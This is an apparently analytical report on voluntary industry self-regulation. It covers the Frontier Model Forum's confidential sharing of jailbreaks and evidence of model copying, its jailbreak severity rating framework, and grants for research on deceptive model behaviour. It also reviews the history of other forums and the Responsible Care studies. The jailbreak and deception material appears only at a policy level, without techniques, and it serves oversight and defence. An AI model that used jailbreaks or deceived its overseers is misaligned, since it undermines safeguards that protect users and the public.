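In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories. They had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which the Forum said had supported their efforts to make their models safer. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which a scientist or a criminal might equally send, such as a question about how a virus spreads. Without shared guidance, each company would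 have to decide alone which of these prompts its models should answer.

If this account is accurate, the exchange has done more than many similar agreements do in a year. But the account gives no numbers or examples, so a reader cannot learn how many warnings the members exchanged, whether all six contributed, or whether any warning led a company to repair a safeguard. The update confirms that members shared something about capabilities of concern, which should be the hardest category for them to share, but this could mean either one short briefing or a regular exchange of test results.

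Some of this secrecy is necessary, but publishing totals would be much less dangerous than publishing details. The Forum could report the number of warnings in each category, the share that led to a change in a model, and how long the change typically took, without identifying a flaw or a company. The totals would have to cover the whole group, since a count for each member would make the most forthcoming company look the least safe.

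The Forum plans to try exchanging information with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. It also wants to create secure channels to governments and to share tools that are too sensitive for general release. These plans would bring the exchange closer to the founding mandate. Sharing with nonmembers would weaken one reason for joining, however, because a company that can get the warnings without being a member may prefer to save the dues. Members still have a reason to share, since an unfixed flaw at a nonmember such as xAI could cause an accident that damages all of their reputations.

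### Catching companies that copy models

The Hindustan Times reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum's private channel to exchange information to detect attempts to copy their models (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

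The copying technique is called distillation. A developer sends large numbers of questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers, which can cost far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions. The members object to "adversarial" distillation, in which a competitor distils their models in breach of the terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of adversarial distillation.

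A copier can spread its requests over several providers, so each provider sees only part of the pattern. By pooling their evidence, providers hope to detect copying more reliably, identify who is behind it and block them. Companies that defend computer networks have long shared details of attacks in this way.

It is debatable whether large-scale copying of models falls within the agreement's purpose. The agreement's definition of a threat covers unauthorised access to a model, which could plausibly include such copying when it breaks the terms of service. However, the declared aim was to manage risks to national security and public safety. The companies argue that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards and so could help a user with a deadly pathogen. A lot of money is also at stake. American officials have reportedly estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's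 laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, though that figure comes from one anonymous source. The three companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on copying.

Sharing evidence about copying serves both safety and profit, so the episode doesn't show which of them motivated the companies. Sharing probably costs a member very little and protects its own sales. Competitors outside the Forum lose out, and no member has to delay a product or spend heavily on something that mainly benefits others. In the example of the six companies, by contrast, none adopted the safety practice, because it cost more than it brought in. Members don't need the threat of fines to cooperate on sharing this evidence, but that doesn't mean they would also cooperate on a costly precaution.

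Distillation became a leading concern only after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, eighteen months after the Forum's launch and eight months after Amazon and Meta joined. It is therefore unlikely to explain why any of the six companies joined, though it could help explain why they stay. If the founders accepted the same three-year minimum that the Forum asks of new members, their minimum terms ended in July 2026. A channel that protects billions of dollars in profit would easily justify dues of about half a million.

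Sharing information for commercial reasons may even be good for safety. Companies that already have a confidential channel can use it to warn each other about a dangerous jailbreak with almost no extra effort, and their security staff will already know one another. The risk is that commercial concerns draw attention away from safety. A week after reporting on the first year of information sharing, the Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation, but it has published many more on biological and cyber risks, so the subject does not dominate its work.

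A case in which safety and profit conflict would be a better test of the members' motives, such as a company telling its rivals about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, knowing they could press it to delay the release. No public account describes a member doing this through the Forum, but because the exchanges are confidential, the public would not know if one had.

People familiar with the exchange told the Hindustan Times that it remained limited because the companies were unsure what competition law allowed them to share about copying. The companies wanted clearer guidance from the government, they said. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for a centre for sharing such information. The legal work behind the March 2025 agreement evidently left some questions open.

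### Briefs, technical reports and grants

The Forum publishes more than one would expect from its budget. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs (short papers on a single topic) and five longer technical reports. The early briefs covered basics such as the meaning of "red teaming", or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Later ones discuss tests for biological risk, the security of AI agents and, in May 2026, incident reporting.

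Several of these papers set out how far the members agree. A May 2025 brief describes an emerging consensus on a core biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for more testing or stronger safeguards. Another, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: results that companies should publish, show only to trusted experts, or keep to themselves. Both papers concern decisions that each company would otherwise make alone, but in the second, companies are also proposing how much the public should learn about tests of their own models.

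Four of the five technical reports, published between April and August 2025, explain how to put a safety framework into practice. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first report covers capability assessments, which test whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a chemical weapon. The Frontier Model Forum calls it a discussion of emerging industry practice and a "snapshot of current practices".

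As a snapshot, the report records what companies do, whereas a standard would set out what they must do and allow others to check. A testable standard for these assessments might set the number of hours experts must spend trying to get dangerous help from a model, or the test score at which the developer must add safeguards. The Forum's introduction to the report contains no such requirement. It describes the industry as a whole without naming any company, and it doesn't mention failed assessments or disagreements among members. A newcomer could still learn a lot from such a report about how to test a model, but an investor or regulator who wanted to know which members do poor testing would need to look elsewhere.

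The Forum came closer to a testable method in November 2026, when it published a system for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security specialists use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the rating combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

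Outsiders can check a method like this by giving the same jailbreak to two assessors and comparing their scores. The Forum intends to run such tests itself and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. The ratings apply to jailbreaks, and in the announcement the Forum sets no consequence for a bad rating and does not ask members to fix severe flaws by a certain date or tell customers about them. All six members except Meta contributed statements of support, but the lack of a statement from Meta is not evidence that it has left the Forum.

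The Forum's other public product is research grants, made through the $12 million AI Safety Fund. The fund began in late 2023 with money from the four founding companies and from philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The grants support work on biological and cyber risks, deceptive behaviour by models and the testing of AI agents.

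One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, which may be the most useful thing to come out of the Forum so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain it and run it on a member's model without relying on the member's account of its own tests. The technical reports don't allow them to do this. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and at the end of 2025 it was waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

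The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first, but the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. As a result, the companies' own association now manages grants for research that may embarrass them. Nothing in the annual report suggests that this has changed any decision, but an independent manager would be easier to trust.

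### A useful channel that outsiders cannot inspect

The best argument for the Forum is that its members would find it hard to replace. Six companies that wanted to exchange secrets in pairs would need 15 separate agreements, each with its own lawyers and confidentiality rules. The Forum gives them one agreement and a neutral office to run it. Members can warn each other about an attack without exposing their intellectual property or, they hope, breaking competition law. At perhaps half a million dollars a year, membership is good value even if a company receives only a few serious warnings.

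A common vocabulary also helps people outside the Forum. If one developer calls a jailbreak critical and another calls the same jailbreak minor, customers and governments cannot tell which is right. Hart Rossman, a security executive at Amazon's cloud business, said the industry had no agreed way to judge such flaws before the new rating system. Shared definitions also make laws easier to write, since legislators can borrow terms the companies already use.

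However, almost everything that would show whether the Forum makes AI safer is private. The public cannot see the evidence of their safety record that companies submit when they apply, or how many warnings they exchange. The published reports describe good practice without identifying which members follow it, so a reader could not tell from the Forum's publications whether a member had ignored all 18 briefs.

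The Forum's defenders can fairly reply that its founders never set it up to police anyone, and that rivals would stop confiding in an office that published their failures. This is a good reason to keep the members' exchanges confidential, but a less convincing defence of the rest of the Forum's work. The members could publish a yearly table showing which of the Forum's recommended practices each of them follows. This would reveal no jailbreaks or trade secrets, but they have apparently chosen not to do it. Three of the four founders are also planning a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models and certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

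## Why do members leave, and what changes when they do?

Any member of a voluntary forum can hurt it by leaving, and this is the main sanction in such bodies because the forum can do very little to a careless member. When a company leaves, the forum loses that company's dues and covers less of the industry. When a campaign group leaves, usually with a public letter, the forum loses some of its claim to independence.

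Human rights groups and companies have left voluntary forums for nearly opposite reasons. Human rights groups left two technology forums, the Global Network Initiative and the Partnership on AI, because they thought the forums could reveal or change too little. Large banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance after membership became a political and legal risk in the United States.

### A resignation over secret orders

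Internet companies, human rights groups, investors and academics founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008. By then, Yahoo had given the Chinese government data that led to the conviction of a journalist, Shi Tao, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. GNI's member companies accept common principles on privacy and free expression, and outside assessors examine how the companies apply them. GNI therefore resembles a forum with outside certification more than the Frontier Model Forum does.

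The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group and a founding member of GNI, resigned on 10 October 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) explained that member companies could not talk about the secret orders they received from the government. EFF therefore felt unable to sign joint statements that relied on the companies' claims about their products' security. It also doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", would find weaknesses that governments had secretly introduced.

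EFF did not accuse the companies of bad faith, and it partly credited GNI for the transparency reports that many of them had begun to publish. It promised to keep sharing information with GNI and its members, but under its own name.

GNI replied that government secrecy made its work more important than ever, according to Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*. It also said it was growing and had just admitted six new members and observers, including LinkedIn and the writers' organisation PEN America. This was a weak answer because the new members had not joined in spite of the resignation. GNI had announced them two days before EFF left, in *New Technology Companies, Human Rights Groups, Investors, and Academics Join GNI* (2013).

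The resignation also seems to have had little effect on GNI's policy. GNI's *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform* (2013) reports that it joined companies and campaigners in November 2013 in an open letter asking Congress to reform surveillance. But GNI had already asked 21 governments in September to let companies speak about the requests they received, so it had probably set this course before EFF left. GNI could not have met EFF's objection, because only governments could lift the gag orders. EFF did benefit from leaving, because its name no longer appeared under statements it could not check.

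The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights later resigned over a change GNI itself had made. The Center's *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (2016) describes how GNI's board voted in spring 2015 to delete every reference to "compliance" from its principles and guidelines. The Center said the aim was to attract a group of telecommunications companies. Assessors would now ask whether a company had committed to the principles and was making a good-faith effort to apply them. The Center objected that every member was presumably doing that already.

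This is the departing Center's account, and the rest of the board may have understood the vote differently. Seven of the telecommunications companies did accept GNI's terms. If the Center is right, the softer wording helped GNI recruit those large companies but contributed to the loss of an academic member.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", as it wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*. It resigned about a year later, in 2020.

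In its letter, Access Now gave three main reasons for leaving. Civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. The Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. And members disagreed so widely that the resulting publications were of little use to a group that wanted governments to ban facial recognition outright.

The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, responded in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons said the work was already influencing companies and mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes, but declined to say which companies had changed anything on fairness and transparency, which made the defence impossible to check. Lyons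 also defended the decision to take no position on facial recognition and announced no change of policy.

The Partnership would have found it very hard to satisfy Access Now on that point because its members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known sellers of facial recognition. In June 2020, during large protests against the police, both companies announced that they would temporarily stop selling it to American police forces. They apparently did so in response to public anger, as the Partnership had not asked them to stop.

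The group that resigned was one of more than 100 members of the Partnership, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights organisations. Other supporters of bans on facial recognition stayed, including Amnesty International, the American Civil Liberties Union and EFF. EFF had left GNI because it could not endorse joint statements, whereas the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Leaving contributors unnamed makes it easier for a critic to stay, but readers cannot tell whether any critic agreed with the paper.

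### The banks

Banks launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative, UNEP FI. Members promised to align the greenhouse gas emissions behind their lending and investments with net zero by 2050, to set targets for 2030 and to report on their progress.

The six largest American banks left the alliance within about a month, starting with Goldman Sachs in December 2024 and ending with JPMorgan on 7 January 2025. None gave an official reason. *Wall Street's top banks quit key alliance* (The Star, 2025), a Bloomberg report, cites people familiar with the decisions who said the banks wanted to shield themselves from political pressure as Donald Trump returned to the White House. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee had just accused financial institutions of forming a "climate cartel". *With JPMorgan gone, all major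 US banks have now left* (Rives, 2025) reports that eleven states were suing the largest asset managers over the coal industry, and that members of Congress had warned banks that belonging to the alliance raised antitrust concerns. In a letter to members on 31 December, the alliance's secretariat also blamed the "political environment".

Five leading Canadian banks left within weeks. Then, on 15 April 2025, the alliance announced that its remaining members had voted to loosen the rules. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* compares the old and new versions:

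| Subject | 2024 rules | April 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Setting targets and an emissions baseline | Mandatory | Recommended |
| Limit on global warming | 1.5°C | Well below 2°C, striving for 1.5°C |
| Supporting the move to a net-zero economy by 2050 | Included | Removed |

In a press release reproduced in Ethical Marketing News' *Net-Zero Banking Alliance renews mandate*, the alliance justified the changes partly by pointing out that many members now faced legal requirements to report on climate. It also argued that banks in different markets needed more flexibility. The chair told Reuters that the new rules better reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy (Furness, 2025, *Banks vote to loosen climate coalition membership rules*). The departures may have shaped the outcome of the strategic review behind the vote, but they did not prompt it, because the review had lasted a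 year and so began well before the American election.

Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left on the day of the announcement because it considered the new rules too weak. It had also voted against the previous version in March 2024 for the same reason, but stayed because it believed it could still influence the other members and was working with a group of like-minded banks. In April 2025 it concluded that it could no longer influence them.

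ESG Today's *HSBC Exits Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) notes that departures slowed for a while after the vote. HSBC then left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. HSBC's *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) credited the alliance with helping banks set their first targets and said HSBC could now build on that foundation itself. UBS (2025) gave almost the same reason. Barclays said more bluntly that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition" (quoted in Banking Dive).

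The alliance's membership had by then fallen from 144 in October 2024 to 126, according to *Barclays joins Wall Street-led exodus from net zero alliance*. It had lost only one member in eight, but those that left included many of its largest banks. On 27 August 2025 it paused its activities and asked members to vote on ending membership altogether (UNEP FI, 2025). The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

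UNEP FI has kept the alliance's guidance available to any bank that wants it since the alliance ended, and in early 2026 it added papers on cement, aviation and shipping. The collective progress reports are now archived, and the last dates from October 2024. Banks can still report on themselves, but nobody now publishes a joint account of members' progress against a shared commitment, which may be the most important loss for outsiders.

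It is much less clear whether the departures changed what banks finance. Most of the departing banks said their own climate goals still stood. Data compiled by Bloomberg show that banks had collectively increased their fossil fuel financing since the alliance began, so membership may not have restrained them much. TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (October 2025) described "little progress or weakened action" at the banks it assessed, 61% of which had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change. These figures do not separate the banks that left from those that stayed.

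### What each kind of departure costs

A forum loses credibility when critics resign, though the loss is hard to measure and the forum can apparently survive it. Two well-known critics resigned from the Global Network Initiative (GNI) within three years, but GNI was still admitting companies and experts in November 2026. Neither resignation is known to have made a company leave.

The resignation letters did inform the public, however. When it left, the Center disclosed that GNI operated on less than $1 million a year in 2016 and planned to admit the telecommunications companies as observers at a steep discount. But the banks' statements were so polite or so brief that reporters had to rely on anonymous sources to explain them. The alliance also kept members' votes secret, so outsiders know how Triodos voted only because Triodos told them.

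Companies' departures do more direct damage because they can prompt other companies to leave. Each large bank that left the banking alliance made membership less useful to those that stayed and made them more conspicuous to hostile politicians. A sister body for investment firms, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, suspended its activities days after losing BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero* (2025) suggests it may have done so to prevent a similar series of departures.

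Of these pressures, the Frontier Model Forum is exposed only to legal and political ones. The burden of compliance is unlikely to drive a member out, because the Forum requires so little. The banks' experience suggests that a competition lawsuit or a hostile administration would be a greater danger, especially as AI companies are already unsure what they may lawfully tell each other. Only companies belong to the Forum, so no critic can embarrass it by resigning. But if one of the six left, the other five would lose that company's warnings about attacks as well as its dues.

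### Do forums lower their requirements to keep companies?

If companies can leave whenever they like, a forum may have to lower its requirements enough to satisfy its most important members. Hans Stegeman, the chief economist of Triodos, believes this happened to the banks. In *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat* (2025), he argues that ambition collapses as soon as voluntary promises are about to have an effect, and calls for binding rules instead.

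When JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and other banks resisted binding targets on climate finance in 2022, the alliance weakened some of its requirements, and the banks stayed. GNI similarly deleted the word "compliance", apparently lowering its standard to attract new companies.

But the alliance raised its requirements once without an evident loss of members. In March 2024 it extended the targets to capital markets business, meaning the shares and bonds that banks help clients issue. For some banks, this is the largest source of their attributed emissions. UNEP FI's *NZBA member banks vote in favour of adopting updated guidelines* (2024) reports that adoption required more than half of the members to vote and two-thirds of those voting to agree, and that the proposal comfortably met both thresholds. The alliance had more than 140 members at the time and 144 seven months later.

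This counterexample has limits. The members led the review themselves, and Triodos complained that the new rules merely encouraged banks to disclose some of their policies. Wall Street banks also do a lot of capital markets business, so the change probably affected them more than most and may have contributed to their leaving nine months later. But they left just after the election, which points more strongly to politics. A much costlier demand, such as the outside certificates that the American chemical industry's association later required, would test members' loyalty more.

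Loosening the rules in 2025 did not save the alliance, though it may have persuaded some banks to stay a little longer, and the chair hoped it would attract new ones. HSBC, UBS and Barclays left after the targets had become optional, which Stegeman's argument does not explain well. Loosening requirements can keep a company that finds them expensive, but it is much less likely to keep one that no longer needs the forum's help or that sees membership itself as the risk.

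Departures can also make it easier to change the rules later. Suppose 100 members vote on weaker requirements under the two-thirds rule that the alliance used in 2024. If 34 oppose the change, it fails with 66% support. If two of those opponents have already resigned in protest, the same 66 votes are 67% of the remaining 98, and the change passes. A member that wants strict rules and belongs to a large minority therefore has a reason to stay. Triodos's vote was no longer likely to make this difference, since the alliance's chair put support for the 2025 changes at 90%.

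### A forum that dismissed its critics

In 1989, a year after launching Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's association set up a Public Advisory Panel of scholars, scientists, activists and community leaders. The association appointed these outside critics and could dismiss them. *Corporate Self-Regulation* gives one participant's account of the panel. Its author, Partridge, is a philosopher who joined in 1994 and favours government regulation.

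The association chose the panel's members, its agenda and the officials who addressed it. The panel had professional facilitators, whom Partridge considered scrupulously neutral, but no research budget and no other staff. Its one valuable privilege was a yearly letter to the association, which the association printed in its annual report. Partridge says the panel tried to be as positive as it honestly could, and was impressed by the plants it visited and by many of their managers. Its main complaint, year after year, was about the industry's lobbying.

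From 1997 the panel met three times a year instead of four, for two days instead of three. Officials increasingly told the panel about policies they had already settled. In 2000 the association renamed itself the American Chemistry Council and adopted the slogan "Good Chemistry Makes it Possible", which the panel met with near derision. That October the association told members that it was reconsidering the panel's future. In December, a couple of days after the Supreme Court decided the presidential election in favour of George W. Bush, it telephoned them to say that the panel would end.

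Partridge suspects that the association was waiting for the election result and would have kept the panel if a Democratic victory had made regulation more likely, but admits that this is speculation. Another explanation in the account is that the executives who had created Responsible Care were retiring and their successors cared less about it.

At the panel's last meeting, in June 2001, Partridge told the association's president that the experience had strengthened Partridge's belief in government regulation. The president expressed disappointment. The association replaced the panel with a "Leadership Dialogue" of more prominent people, which ended in 2006, according to Partridge.

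## Do members behave more safely than non-members?

To compare members of a voluntary forum with non-members, researchers need a measure of safety that covers both. For the American chemical industry, they can use the reports of toxic emissions that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected since 1987 from all but the smallest plants, whether or not their owners belong to Responsible Care. Studies that use these reports have found no good evidence that members cut pollution faster than other companies, although members seem to have had fewer serious accidents. AI has no such register, so researchers have had to score what companies say and publish.

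### What chemical companies promised

The chemical industry created Responsible Care in response to the damage that the 1984 Bhopal disaster and other well-publicised events had done to its reputation. King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Members of the industry's main trade association ratified the programme in October 1989, and all of them had to adopt it.

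Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Three of the codes covered preventing pollution, running chemical processes safely and protecting employees inside the plant. The other three covered emergency planning with the local community, safe transport, and care for products after they left the factory.

The codes prescribed activities and let members choose their own targets. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association offered help to members that fell behind, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

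### Which companies joined

King and Lenox used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Membership among these companies grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 by 1996. Most members were large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by how dangerous each one is, based on how small a spill the EPA treats as an emergency. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each branch of the industry, they then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, so a maker of artificial fibres was compared with other fibre makers and not with producers of industrial gases, which are much cleaner.

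By this measure, companies that were dirtier than others in their branch were more likely to be members in 1990, as were companies in dirty branches. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but reputation seems to have mattered too, since large companies, well-known companies and those that made little besides chemicals also joined more often. Companies that joined or left between 1991 and 1996 were much like the existing members, so the programme was not gaining dirtier companies and losing cleaner ones.

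Members may also have looked dirtier than they were. A company with a serious environmental programme might count its emissions more carefully and so report more, and one with unusually productive workers would emit more per employee without being careless. King and Lenox raise both possibilities.

### How fast members improved

A dirty company can become cleaner after it joins, so King and Lenox separately measured how fast companies improved. Between 1990 and 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 points a year. That gap is small, given that most companies' scores lay within about 0.8 points of the average, but chance would not easily explain it.

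In a stricter test, King and Lenox compared each company with itself at different times, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between companies, including their reporting habits. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the result was too uncertain to rule out chance. The test relied on companies that joined or left during those years, and there were few of them. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that membership had slowed improvement, but they were more confident that it had not sped it up.

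The reports also cover three years before the programme began. From 1990 onwards, non-members cut their total emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' cuts accelerated by only about 2 points. This difference remained under the stricter test.

The most obvious explanation is that Responsible Care had little effect on its members. King and Lenox suggest that it had more effect on companies outside the programme, perhaps because campaigners and neighbours turned their attention to them. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. If Responsible Care contributed to that fall, comparing members with non-members would not show it, because the comparison measures only the difference between the two groups. The later studies of the programme compare the same groups and have the same limitation.

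### Correcting for the choice to join

Companies choose whether to join, which can distort a comparison of members with non-members. The comparison will understate the programme's effect if the companies that join are those that find it hardest to cut pollution, and overstate it if they were going to clean up anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this distortion. They also distrusted the ratio of one year's production to the previous year's, which King and Lenox had used, among other figures, to estimate plant size. Plants reported this ratio so inconsistently that one whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

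Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used what economists call instrumental variables, which here are circumstances that push a company into the programme without affecting pollution at the plant under study. Suppose regulators in New Jersey put pressure on Dow, making membership more attractive to the company. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The study also used three other circumstances: whether a company had been in the programme the year before, whether it had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and how common membership was among other plants in the same branch of the industry.

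Correcting for self-selection made a large difference to the results. In the raw figures for 1990 to 2000, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% a year among non-members, but members had started out dirtier and differed in many other ways. A regression without the correction showed about 20% more pollution per employee at members' plants than at other plants. The correction reduced this difference to between 3% and 5%, too small to distinguish from zero.

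These results come from an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would have offset about four years of decline.

The estimated increase in pollution moved from almost nothing to 16% between versions, so it is weak evidence that Responsible Care made pollution worse. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average. In the early version, the most favourable end of the likely range was a cut of only 2%.

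The method also assumes that nothing Dow learns in New Jersey makes it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. This is doubtful, since a company will probably copy what works from one plant to another. The method would then wrongly attribute the resulting improvement in Louisiana to Responsible Care, which in this example would make the programme look more effective than it is.

Averages can hide plants for which the programme worked. In the early version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a statistically significant reduction in pollution at only about 1% of members' plants. The plants that had polluted most responded best, perhaps because other members pressured them or taught them better methods.

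### Fewer accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. In their slides on the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they define a reportable accident as one that kills at least one person or puts three in hospital.

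A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a much smaller difference of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% if the starting rate was the same. Matching cannot account for factors missing from the data, such as how seriously managers take safety.

The larger estimate, 69%, has a different weakness, because it assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by pushing companies to join. But a company that replaces leaking valves to satisfy a pollution inspector may also prevent an explosion, so the true effect could be well below 69%. Even if the smaller estimate is right, membership would save $180 million a year, about 4 to 6% of what accidents cost the American chemical industry.

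One possible reason members have fewer accidents but no less pollution is that accidents do more harm to the companies themselves. An accident stops production, destroys equipment and makes the news, while a plant can emit the same chemicals every day without much notice. Barnett and King found that after Bhopal, an accident at one company lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business, so members had a stronger common interest in preventing accidents than in cutting routine emissions. If this explanation is right, a voluntary programme can improve safety where carelessness is expensive for the companies, but it will do less about harm that falls mainly on outsiders.

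### After the auditors arrived

The association rebuilt Responsible Care in 2002. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's vice-president, Terry Yosie, said it was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously. He wrote that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members had to follow a security programme with outside verification.

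*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) gives another reason for the overhaul. Laws and regulations covered only 13% of the programme's activities in 1988 but 75% by 2002, so the old codes added little to what the law already required.

Certification by outside auditors became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. The auditors visit a company's headquarters and plants to check that it has a system for setting environmental and safety goals and reviewing its progress, but they do not require any particular level of emissions.

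Two studies tested whether third-party certification helped. Both compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same years, so an equal fall in emissions in both groups, for example, would not be credited to certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

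This design controls for lasting differences between the two groups and for anything that affected both equally, such as a recession. It assumes that without certification the two groups would have changed at the same pace. It also works best when the periods before and after certification are clearly separate, but members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and some may have prepared early. Serious accidents are rare, so the design could easily miss a modest improvement.

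Both studies measure what certification added to an existing programme, so they do not contradict the finding that members had fewer accidents in the 1990s. But they weaken the idea that an outside auditor is enough to make a programme without penalties effective. An auditor who checks procedures can confirm that a company holds review meetings and sets goals, even if those goals are easy to meet.

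The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) covers only the association's members, so its figures cannot show whether they behave more safely than non-members. It reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that, since 2017, members have cut their emissions of sulphur oxides by 45% and of nitrogen oxides by 19%. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, while the number of facilities reporting them rose by 14%. Other companies may have done just as well under the same laws.

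### What AI companies promised the White House

Nobody can repeat these studies for AI, because developers do not report any figure comparable to pounds of arsenic. But researchers can check what companies have published against what they promised.

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

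- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses;
- share information about risks with other companies and governments;
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
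- study risks to society;
- use AI on major problems such as climate change.

The White House created no mechanism to check whether they did any of this.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently answered them for all 16 companies. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The team accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a "no" means the team found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise.

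The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give its average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because Palantir scores zero in the text but full marks in the detailed results. The second-weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which averaged 34%, with half of the companies scoring zero.

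The low scores for reward schemes are better evidence of a neglected promise than the low scores for weight security. A company has good reason to say little about how it guards its weights, since a detailed account would help a thief, but a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated content, but many of them don't make models that produce sound or images, so they got the points automatically. Some promises were also too vague for a company to fail. Meta earned the point for protecting children by citing its work with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

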